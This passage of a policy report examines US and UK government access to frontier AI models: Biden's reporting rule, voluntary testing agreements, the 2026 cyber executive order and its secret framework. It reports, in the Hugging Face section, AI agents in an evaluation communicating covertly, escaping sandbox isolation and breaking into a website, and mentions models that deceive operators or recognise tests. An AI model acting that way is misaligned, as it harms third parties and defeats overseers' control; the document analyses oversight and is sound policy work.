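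Parts of Mehra's case are weak. Mehra attributes the reporting duty to vague worries about bias, job losses and ethics, but the order raises those in its opening sections. Section 4.2, which imposes the duty, refers to national defence and critical infrastructure, and the tests it lists concern weapons, hacking and self-replication. The major questions argument also seems weak, because BIS estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year for all companies together, or about 330 hours each if there were 15. Mehra fears that compliance would delay products, but companies did not need approval before releasing them.

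The objection about purpose is harder to answer. Mehra relies on a 1990s case about federal purchasing, in which an appeals court looked for a clear "nexus", or connection, between a president's order and the aims of the statute behind it. The Commerce Department could point to some uses of the data that fit the Act. Wilson Sonsini's law firm memo, *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, noted that the data might lead to government funding for new models. But quarterly reports from a handful of companies, with no end date, look more like supervision than a study of suppliers. Bullock and colleagues concede that earlier surveys each covered a single point in time and that using the power so aggressively in peacetime was unusual. President George H. W. Bush had warned in 1992 that collecting such industrial data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately into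 the lives of Americans" who own and work in businesses.

The one-off survey of January 2024 probably had a sound legal basis, since it resembled what BIS had done for decades. The permanent rule was more open to challenge, though the broad definition of national defence would have given the government a good chance of defending it. The two sides also disagreed less than their rhetoric suggests. Mehra accepts that a president could use the Act to make AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities, provided the order addressed specific foreign threats. No court settled the question before the scheme ended, and LawAI had concluded from the public comments that a lawsuit was unlikely.

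In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the same Act to make Anthropic give up limits on how people could use its Claude models, Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) reported. Lawfare, a legal publication, judged that Hegseth was probably relying on the Act's power to compel production, which is far stronger than the power to ask questions. Biden's order had made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the Act doesn't apply to AI at all, but it did not make every demand under the Act lawful.

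### The revocation

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. It was one of 78 orders and memoranda he cancelled in *Executive Order 14148* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) reported that the revocation immediately halted the reporting requirements. BIS had never finalized its rule, and a general freeze on new regulations stopped it from doing so.

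Three days later Trump signed another order (Federal Register, 2025) telling officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Where the law allowed, agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind any action that conflicted with the new policy of sustaining American dominance in AI.

Trump could not revoke section 705, and he left in place the older executive order that delegates the power to the Commerce Department. BIS could still have surveyed AI companies, but it no longer had a presidential instruction to do so. In his own order of June 2026, Trump asks developers to take part in a voluntary review, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The reporting duties now in force come from American states and the European Union.

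Almost nothing is public about the answers BIS had already collected. In its proposal, BIS did not name the companies it had surveyed or give their number. The Defense Production Act forbids officials to publish such information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm the national defence. BIS treats even a company's participation in a survey as confidential. In 2024 the journalist Aaron Holmes filed a Freedom of Information Act request with NIST for copies of the reports. The request page lists it as awaiting a response (Holmes, 2024, in *AI disclosures*).

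BIS can release survey results in aggregate, and it expected to do so for a survey of the microelectronics industry, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions* on that survey. This is harder for frontier AI because at most 15 companies, and perhaps far fewer, were over the thresholds, so even a total could reveal one company's answer. Trump did not tell officials to delete or return the answers in either of his January 2025 orders. They are presumably still in the Commerce Department's files, but any training plans from early 2024 are now badly out of date.

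## What do developers share by agreement?

The US institute kept its access to frontier models when President Trump ended the reporting duty in January 2025, because that access came from voluntary agreements with developers. The American and British institutes get most of their information about unreleased models through such agreements.

### The American agreements

The US AI Safety Institute announced its first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, on 29 August 2024. Both were memoranda of understanding, which are not legally binding (Jackson 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to "major new models" before and after their release. It would also research how to measure and reduce risks with the companies, and work with the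 British institute to suggest safety improvements to them.

When the companies signed, they had some reason to expect regulation if they did not cooperate. Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic sign deals with US govt for AI research and testing* (2024) noted that California legislators were about to vote on a broad AI bill. The governor vetoed it a month later.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of developers with agreements to five. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. MeriTalk confirms that the renegotiated agreements were the 2024 ones with Anthropic and OpenAI.

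NIST did not say which terms had changed. In its 2024 announcement it wrote about safety risks in general, but in the 2026 one it wrote about national security and "the state of international AI competition", and did not mention the British institute. The two institutes still work together, and jointly tested Kimi K3 in July 2026.

### The British promises and memoranda

In June 2023, before Britain had an AI safety institute, Rishi Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the government "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. At Bletchley Park that November, a larger group of companies agreed that governments should have a role in testing new models before and after release.

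These promises were very open to interpretation. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading developers had still not let the British institute test their latest models before release. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, objected to companies having to meet separate demands in every country, and said Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. Access soon improved, and Anthropic gave the British institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet to test before its launch in June 2024.

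British ministers have since signed wider memoranda with Anthropic (February 2025), OpenAI (July 2025) and Google DeepMind (December 2025). These also cover matters such as using AI in public services and supporting economic growth, so ministers could lose that help if they press a company too hard for access. Google DeepMind also signed a separate research agreement with the institute in December 2025, promising to share models, data and ideas for joint work on subjects such as monitoring a model's written reasoning. None of these documents gives the institute a legal right to test a model.

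### One test from start to finish

An American developer that tells CAISI about a model well before release has more time to fix whatever the testers find, but the testers are more likely to get an unfinished version. NIST has not said how much notice the agreements require. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, has since introduced a 30-day access window for some models.

The developer then decides what kind of access to give. Usually the model stays on the developer's servers, and the testers send it prompts over a connection much like a paying customer's. But ordinary customer access is often not enough. A tester who can't read the model's full reasoning may miss a passage that identifies the task as a possible test, and usage limits can stop a long cyber task before it is finished.

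NIST says developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. If a model can solve 60% of a set of hacking tasks but its safeguards make it refuse a third of the tasks, regardless of difficulty, it will score only 40%. An attacker who got past the refusals, or a thief who stole the weights and trained the refusals out, could use the model to solve the full 60%.

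Testers also need the normal version to find out how well the safeguards work. In the work on biological misuse that OpenAI described in September 2025, the British institute had both kinds of access. OpenAI gave it versions of the model that would not refuse, and let it turn particular protections on and off. The institute could also read the reasoning of the system that monitored conversations for misuse. An outsider would see only a refusal, but testers with that information can tell which layer of protection stopped an attack and concentrate on getting past it.

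CAISI brings in specialists from other agencies through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chairs. The US AI Safety Institute set up the taskforce in November 2024. NIST says evaluators from across government may take part in tests and regularly give feedback through the taskforce.

Some of this testing has to happen in classified settings because the questions can be secret. A tester who sent them to a company's ordinary servers would reveal what the government knows and what it worries about. The agreements therefore allow testing in classified environments, though NIST does not describe the arrangements. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, was already doing such testing. Anthropic disclosed in November 2024 that the agency had been testing one of its models in a top-secret environment since April.

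CAISI then tells the developer what it found. The feedback is most useful when it is specific enough for engineers to reproduce the problem, as it was with the flaws in ChatGPT Agent. NIST calls the resulting changes "voluntary product improvements". The developer decides whether to make them and whether to delay the release.

The public may never hear about an institute's test. The two institutes published their joint report on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet four weeks after its release and their report on o1 about two weeks after, so outsiders could not comment on either report before the launch. For later American models, the public has had to rely mostly on what developers choose to say about the American institute's tests.

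### What the count of 40 includes

By 5 May 2026 CAISI had completed "more than 40 such evaluations", or about two a month since the first agreements. Some were of advanced models that were still unreleased, but the total is not a count of models tested before release. Just before giving that figure, NIST mentions evaluation before release, assessment after release and "other research", and it does not say how many of the evaluations were of each kind.

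It is also unclear what counts as one evaluation. Three tests of successive versions of the same model could count as one or three, and a week of running question sets might count the same as two months of attacking safeguards. The number shows that developers regularly give CAISI access to their models, but not what share of new frontier models CAISI saw or whether it saw them early enough to matter.

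### What the agreements leave open

NIST has described the agreements only in general terms. The 2024 announcement covers "major new models" but does not specify who decides which models are major. A developer could reasonably leave out a small update, yet better tools or a larger token budget can make an existing model much more capable at hacking. An agreement built around public release might also never apply to a model that a company uses only internally.

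Timing is equally vague. A company could give CAISI access two months or two days before launch, and either would count as access before release. NIST does not say whether a company should wait for the results. A non-binding memorandum gives testers no power to postpone the launch if they find a serious problem on the last day.

A company can also refuse a particular request, such as one for a model without safeguards, and remain a partner in good standing. It may have good reason to refuse, since such a model would be dangerous if stolen. The institute would have to accept the refusal or use the goodwill it had built up to persuade the company.

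How the government uses the findings may be the most sensitive of these matters. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also controls exports, and CAISI's taskforce includes security agencies. A company that helps CAISI discover an alarming capability may be giving the department a reason to restrict the model. NIST's announcements contain no promise that other officials won't use the results this way. Companies may share less if they come to expect such use.

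### Incidents are harder to share than models

Under an access agreement, an institute learns about a model at a chosen moment, but an incident can happen at any time, including during a developer's own tests. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides from a workshop on 14 May 2026, distinguishes two ways to pass on such news. Information sharing is an ongoing exchange between companies, researchers and governments, meant to help everyone learn and prevent harm. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated government body about an event that meets set criteria.

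The agreements, as NIST describes them, support information sharing, such as a developer warning others about a trick its agents had used to escape a sandbox. NIST mentions no duty to report incidents, such as telling an agency which company a developer's agents had broken into, and when. It also mentions no reporting deadline and no definition of a serious incident.

The workshop was part of NIST's work on incident readiness. The slides for it, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), quote the AI Action Plan, which calls for adding AI to the procedures that government and business already use for other incidents. The plan also calls for NIST, including CAISI, to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries on standards and response frameworks. NIST planned to use the workshop to find gaps in its existing guidance and identify types of incident beyond cybersecurity, such as misuse.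 CAISI and NIST's Information Technology Laboratory would then use the results to develop new recommendations.

This kind of guidance can cover whom a company should call, which logs it should keep and how it should shut down an agent. It helps companies prepare, but a company that doesn't want to share information can ignore it.

*AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes stricter rules than the voluntary agreements, which don't guarantee that the government will hear about an incident or have a say in the response. A developer would have to write a "national security case" before deploying a frontier system. After an incident, it would notify a government agency, which would then help to change the company's safety and security procedures.

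### The Hugging Face break-in

Two months after the workshop, in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, the model-hosting site. METR later found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

An institute would want immediate notice of an event like this. The British and American testers run similar cyber evaluations and might have had the same weakness in their own sandboxes. They could also have warned other developers without naming OpenAI.

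The press coverage doesn't make clear what OpenAI told the institutes, or when. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* discusses the break-in and its consequences but doesn't mention a notice to either institute. OpenAI could have told them privately, but the public can't check, because the agreements include no published reporting rule against which to judge the company.

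Duball relays a New York Times report that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before the break-in, and that the company ignored them. The report also said that executives had called for faster testing, which went ahead without appropriate security checks. If that account is right, the most useful warning was in internal emails well before July, and access to a finished model would not have revealed it.

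### The pact of September 2026

Public anger over the break-in and similar incidents led to a new voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta came up with the idea and circulated the draft, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026).

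Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out the four layers of control that each company promised:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems "in unintended ways"
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment
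- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems

The reports go to the company's board. As Webindia123 describes the text, none of the four layers requires a company to tell the government about an incident or gives CAISI access to a model. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, which may help them learn from one another's mistakes.

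The signatories are not quite the same companies that had testing agreements with CAISI.

| Company | Testing agreement announced by May 2026 | September 2026 pact |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | yes, since 2024 | signed |
| OpenAI | yes, since 2024 | signed |
| Google | yes, through Google DeepMind | signed |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | yes | signed |
| Microsoft | yes | attended, did not sign |
| Meta | no | signed |
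| Nvidia | no | signed |
| Amazon | no | attended, did not sign |

Meta, whose chief executive drafted the pact, could thus keep all its promises under it without ever showing CAISI an unreleased model.

Trump called the pact "morally binding", but AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) found no mechanism for holding a company liable if it broke its word. Eric Barbry, a French lawyer, asked who would punish such a company, but thought firms could not simply ignore a public promise. Elon Musk, who signed for xAI, said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework". The British government had launched its institute three years earlier to stop companies from marking their own homework.

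Much of the pact was not new. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) point out in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) was more positive about this approach to self-regulation in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

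The pact originally had no timetable. In early December the companies agreed on one with a government task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting by the same date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the commitments remain voluntary.

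### Does voluntary access produce more candour?

One argument for voluntary access is that developers have provided prototype safeguards, helpful engineers and quick answers when a test breaks. A law can require a company to submit a model for testing, but it is difficult to write one that requires this kind of help. A company that expects free expert advice has reason to show testers where it thinks its defences are weak, while the threat of a penalty gives it reason to let its lawyers decide the minimum it must share.

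Agreements are also easier to change than laws. NIST says it drafted the 2026 agreements to allow quick responses to advances in AI. The 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI outlasted the change of president that ended the compulsory reports, and CAISI later renegotiated them to suit the new administration. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the general approach of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. In a study of security practices at AI companies, RAND warns that overly strict requirements could limit innovation and shut out small firms.

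Critics reply that candour matters most when a company has the most to lose by it. A company that finds a dangerous capability a week before launch, with a rival about to release its own model, could lose a great deal by telling CAISI. RAND also lists competitive pressure among the reasons to doubt self-regulation. Lawsuits add to the risk, since a frank account of an incident may later help the people suing over it. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in.

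Careful developers are also more likely to sign voluntary access agreements, while a reckless one can decline or offer only a token test. Economists argue that customers' suspicion can partly correct this. If customers know that good firms disclose their results, they will suspect any firm that doesn't, so even mediocre firms will disclose to avoid looking like the worst. But this works only if outsiders can see who has disclosed. CAISI has published a total without a list of models, so a company that withholds a model doesn't lose its customers' trust.

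More than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, called in September 2026 for mandatory testing and independent reviews of the most advanced models, AFP reported. The United States and Britain, which have the two oldest institutes, did not sign the declaration. Microsoft has since taken a position similar to that of the signatories. Its *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) argues that government testing before release should be compulsory "at the true frontier", where capabilities may be new and the government's expertise and secret data are most valuable. Microsoft has a commercial interest in this position, because large firms can afford such tests more easily than small ones. Even so, its support weakens the claim that developers would cooperate only if testing were voluntary.

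There is little evidence on how compulsory disclosure compares with voluntary disclosure. Companies' answers under Biden's order are secret, so nobody outside government can tell whether they were more or less candid than what the institutes get by agreement. The record of voluntary access is also one-sided, because companies publicise the flaws they fixed and have no reason to publicise the requests they refused.

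The two sides are partly arguing about different kinds of information, which a government could treat differently, as American aviation rules already do. Since 1976 pilots have been able to report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA, which can't punish them, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported this way. Airlines must still notify federal investigators of every accident. A similar system for AI would require developers to report serious incidents and let an institute test their most capable models, but leave prototypes, half-understood problems and near misses to voluntary agreements. The case for a legal minimum seems strongest for incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, where the facts are relatively easy to define and other developers may need a warning within hours.

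## What does the June 2026 executive order ask of developers?

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, asks developers to let the government examine models with advanced hacking abilities before other outsiders get them. Participation is voluntary, as it is under the agreements with the US institute, but different agencies are in charge: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The NSA spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, while CISA helps to defend civilian ones.

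### What section 3 says

Most of the order is about cyber defence. It directs agencies to harden their own networks and set up a clearing house, since named Gold Eagle, where government and industry coordinate the search for software flaws. Agencies must also help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better defensive tools, including the most capable AI models where appropriate. Section 3, which covers those models, gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to create a benchmark and a framework for access (official text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

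Agencies had to create a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring advanced cyber capabilities and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order gives no score, list of tasks or other definition. The NSA's director decides which models are covered after consulting the national cyber director (the president's cybersecurity adviser), the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Department of War. Agencies share assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to see its own result.

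Read strictly, the order has the NSA's director set the threshold but doesn't name anyone to decide whether a particular model has crossed it. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) assumes that the NSA decides this too. The drafters probably meant this, since few other bodies could apply a classified benchmark.

Agencies had to design the framework together with developers. Under it, a developer can:

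- ask the government whether a model under development counts as a covered frontier model
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days
- work with the government to choose the "trusted partners" that will get the model early, so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure

Section 3 ends by stating that it must not be read as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models.

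### When the 30 days run

Under the order, the 30 days come before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The Congressional Research Service reads it this way, and gives critical infrastructure companies as an example of such partners. Many journalists instead described the 30 days as a preview before public release. For example, Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, wrote that the government would get up to 30 days to assess models before their release.

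A covered model therefore goes to the government, then to the trusted partners, and then to the public. The order doesn't set how long the partners have the model before its public release, so the government could have it for much longer than 30 days before the public does. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered the government two days would still comply. If a developer plans to release a model straight to the public, the order doesn't give a date from which to count back the 30 days.

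The White House had postponed signing the order in May. According to Traders Union's *White House delay on AI testing order raises regulatory risk*, policy concerns caused the delay, and the postponed version proposed a voluntary review of 90 days before release. The signed order cut this to 30 days. The cut may be smaller than it looks if the 90 days ran up to public release, as that description suggests, because the 30 days end earlier. If a developer gave partners two months with a model after the full 30 days, the total time before public release would again be about 90 days.

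### One model's path through the process

Suppose a developer wants to give a new model to trusted partners on 1 March 2027.

1. In January, the developer asks the government whether the model is likely to count as covered. Its engineers can run public hacking benchmarks, but they can't compare the scores with a threshold they haven't seen.
2. The government runs the classified benchmark. This already requires some access to the model, and the order doesn't settle whether that time counts towards the 30 days.
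3. If the model is below the threshold, the order asks for nothing more. If it is above, the developer can give the government access from 30 January, on terms that cover confidentiality, security, insider threats and intellectual property.
4. The developer and the government agree on a list of trusted partners.
5. On 1 March, the partners get the model and start using it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.
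6. The developer releases the model to the public when it chooses. If the partners have had it for four weeks, this is 29 March, 58 days after the government's access began.

The developer can drop out at any step, and the order contains no penalty for doing so. It also gives the agencies no power to stop the release if they find something alarming. They can ask the developer to wait or fix the problem, much as the US institute can under its agreements.

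Developers take on some risk by joining. The Congressional Research Service expects participants to face more probing questions about their models' design, training data and safety tests, and warns that federal systems holding such details could attract attackers. The order promises "appropriate" protection but also states that it creates no rights anyone can enforce against the government. A developer worried about leaks would therefore want the protections written into a separate contract.

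### The US institute's place

The order doesn't mention CAISI, as the US institute was then called, and mentions CAISI's parent agency, NIST, once. The three lead agencies must consult the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, when they design the benchmark and the framework. NIST is not among the officials the NSA's director must consult about the threshold.

This is a small role for the agency whose staff had been testing frontier models for almost two years. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a memo by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier models before deployment, but CAISI had announced three new testing agreements four weeks earlier. The order does not change those agreements, so a developer could have to deal with two sets of government testers for the same model.

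In practice they may overlap. CAISI's taskforce already included experts from the NSA, and Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that people expected the new framework to mirror evaluations already under way. The order also allows the lead agencies to bring in others "as appropriate", so those agencies decide whether the institute has any role beyond consultation.

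### The August framework

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, White House staff went through it with invited companies. The Next Web reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, while Semafor's sources said those companies and Meta had not seen the details before the meeting. Both reports could be true if the draft changed or the companies saw only part of it.

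Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from anonymous sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They described a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but said the framework does not clearly define either condition. During the government's review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part. At the meetings, officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible instead of early versions.

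Because testing happens so close to release, a serious flaw found in the fourth week could force a developer to choose between delaying the model and releasing it in an unsafe state.

The framework excludes open models, and Axios' sources said the text rules out reading it as a restriction on open models that are already public. The order itself does not exempt open models. A framework of this kind could do little about the leading Chinese open-weight models, whose developers have no obvious reason to submit them to the NSA. But a review would be more useful for an American open-weight model than for a closed one, because nobody can recall open weights after release.

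The framework may also be broader than Trump's order, which defined covered models by their cyber capabilities. The phrase "national security risks" could include help with biological or chemical weapons. Without the framework's text, outsiders can't tell whether agencies intended the broader scope or the phrase is only a loose summary.

### Attempts to see the text

Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details of the framework. The order requires agencies to classify the benchmarking process, but it doesn't require them to publish the framework or keep it secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished. In October, Conner's Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still asked which models the framework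 covers, who has access to it and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

The last of these matters to the British institute because it tests unreleased American models. If Britain did not count as a trusted partner, a developer that followed the framework strictly might have to make British testers wait. The British government did not respond to Axios' questions about access.

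Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, asked four agencies for the text on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to government records unless an exemption applies. It sued on 1 September. In *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), the group says it also wants to know which companies take part and what legal authority the framework rests on. Its court filing, *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), alleges that new frontier models "are moving through the secret review process now".

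The White House science office soon released 132 pages, but officials had blacked out nearly everything of interest, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The pages did show that Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, took part in the discussions.

In a second answer on 30 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government did this despite an agreement it had reached with Protect Democracy in September. The government had to supply an index of the withheld records, which lists a seven-page document called "Voluntary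 AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July, and a draft executive order on AI security from 24 May. The draft order might show whether the 90-day window had already shrunk by then.

The government cited three exemptions for the framework, covering classified information, information that another law protects, and privileged internal communications such as drafts and legal advice. The last exemption seems a poor fit for a finished document that officials had already discussed with companies. The other two could still justify withholding parts of it, and a judge may have to decide how much.

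### The 2023 and 2026 orders compared

| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Defense Production Act | no particular statute |
| Trigger | published amounts of computing power, mainly 10^26 operations in training | a classified threshold for cyber capabilities |
| Information sought | training plans, security of model weights, safety test results | access to the model itself, for up to 30 days |
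| Recipient | the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security | "the Federal Government", with the NSA setting the threshold |
| Duty | compulsory reports | voluntary access |

Trump didn't need a particular statute because he didn't order companies to do anything. The reports Biden required gave officials only documents, whereas Trump's order lets government experts run their own tests, but only if the developer agrees.

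The 2026 order also has a different trigger from Biden's, a capability threshold instead of a computing threshold. A company could work out for itself whether it was over the computing threshold, but it has to ask the government whether its model is a covered frontier model. However, a capability threshold can cover a small model that is unusually good at hacking, which the general threshold in Biden's order would have missed.

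### How voluntary is it?

Christopher Koopman, head of the technology policy group Abundance Institute, objects that only half of the scheme is voluntary. In a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), he wrote that developers choose whether to give access, but that the NSA attaches the label using "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest".

This is right about the text, though the NSA can't easily test an unreleased model without the developer's help. It could test a released one like any other customer. The order attaches no duty to the label, but a company might reasonably worry about how other officials would use it. Section 3 rules out licensing only under that section, and a later clause preserves all of agencies' existing powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers, export controls, against two of Anthropic's models ten days after Trump signed the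 order.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article by Conner for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that such pressure has made the programme voluntary in name only. Its main evidence is the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on 26 June. OpenAI had planned to release the model openly, but at the government's request it started with a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

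The launch looks a lot like the order's sequence of government first, then partners, then the public, although agencies didn't finish the framework until five weeks later. It also shows that a request can delay a public release even when nobody has formal power to block it. The timing suggests that OpenAI agreed because of what had happened to Anthropic, but OpenAI described the request as part of its continuing contact with the government, and it may have shared the government's concerns. "De facto licensing" is probably too strong a term for the order alone, but it is a fairer description of the order combined with a credible threat of export controls.

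### Is the secrecy justified?

The case for secrecy is strongest for the benchmark's tasks, because secrecy helps keep them out of models' training data. Some tasks may also draw on what the agency knows about breaking into real networks, and publishing those could help attackers.

The arguments for and against publishing the threshold are more evenly balanced. Publishing it would tell other governments roughly what level of hacking ability worries the United States, and a developer might keep its model's measured score just below the threshold. But if it stays secret, developers can't plan releases around it, and outsiders can't check whether the NSA treats two rivals' models alike. The agency could perhaps publish a description, such as the ability to complete a certain type of attack without human help, and keep the exact tasks and score secret.

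There seems to be much less reason to keep the ordinary rules secret. Smaller developers would learn a lot from the conditions for joining and the way officials choose partners, while hackers would learn nothing useful. Semafor noted that companies left out of the briefing could struggle to decide whether to opt in. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) quotes critics who warned that the government might be quietly deciding who gets a head start. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that groups on the left and right want the framework published, and that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

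Keeping the choice of trusted partners secret could also hide favouritism. Conner imagines the administration giving one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and refusing it to the other. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the public would have no way of finding out if it did.

### Only cyber risk

The order's benchmark covers only hacking. A model that could guide a novice through making a biological virus would fall below the threshold if it was mediocre at hacking. A model that often deceived its operators might also fall below it. Biden's definition covered both dangers, at least for large models.

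There were practical reasons to start with hacking. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had just shown how quickly models' hacking skills were improving, and early access is clearly useful for cyber defence because a bank can patch a flaw that a model finds. It is less clear how early access would help a trusted partner protect itself against a model that is good at designing pathogens. CAISI also continued to test for chemical and biological risks under its own agreements, but those are voluntary too, and the order gives developers no new reason to cooperate on anything except hacking.

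### Independent assessors

Even people who accept a secret benchmark may not want the NSA to both design the test and judge the results. The agency has rare expertise in attacking networks, which makes it a natural choice to set the standard. But if it chooses poor tasks or misreads a result, outsiders don't have the information to notice. The NSA also has its own interests, because it uses software flaws for espionage as well as defending against them. A model that finds such flaws is therefore useful to the agency as well as a threat.

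In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan (Iris) Liu proposes adding outside assessors, whom the Department of War would appoint from the federally funded research and development centres, non-governmental bodies that work mainly for government sponsors. Liu's candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure facilities and experience in AI and cybersecurity, and they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in the government's programme for approving cloud services.

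Liu also proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, in consultation with the NSA and CISA. The criteria would depend on what an organisation does, so a water company could see whether it qualified and a rejected applicant could see why. This would give NIST a public role it lacks under the order, and would not require anyone to reveal the benchmark.

Both proposals seem workable, though the research centres would be more independent of developers than of the government. Several rely for much of their funding on the Department of War, which includes the NSA. An extra assessor would also need time, as Liu acknowledges, and the access window is at most 30 days. To save time, the centres could check the benchmark and threshold in advance and review a sample of the NSA's decisions afterwards.

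## Can an institute order a developer to do anything?

Neither the American nor the British institute can make a company hand over a model, answer a question or postpone a release, and a developer that ignores them breaks no law. Other bodies have such powers, including the European Union's AI Office, a few American states and, under a much older law, the US Federal Trade Commission. Several bills in Congress would create new powers, but only some would give them to the American institute.

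### An American institute without a statute

A federal agency can impose a duty on a company only if a statute allows it, and NIST's statutes are mostly about measurement. In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, for example, Congress directed NIST to support research on measuring AI systems and to develop voluntary standards for them. Because the Commerce Department put the institute inside NIST, the institute could have no more power over companies than NIST had.

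No statute establishes the institute either. Congress has come closest in the joint explanatory statement for the 2026 budget, which sets aside up to $10 million for NIST's work through the centre, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*. The spending committees use such statements to explain how they expect an agency to use its money. Agencies usually comply, since the same committees write the next budget, but the statement is not the text of the law. The $10 million is also a maximum, so the department could spend less.

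The executive branch can rename, redirect or close an office that exists by executive decision. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, changed the institute's name and aims in June 2025 without a vote in Congress, and he could reassign its staff just as easily. If Congress established the institute by law, a hostile secretary could still leave posts empty or ignore its findings, but could not lawfully abolish it.

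Congress could make the institute permanent by law without giving it power over companies, so every developer would still be free to refuse its requests.

### Britain's promised bill

No Act of Parliament gives the British institute powers of its own, and ministers narrowed its scope in February 2025 with only a speech and a press release.

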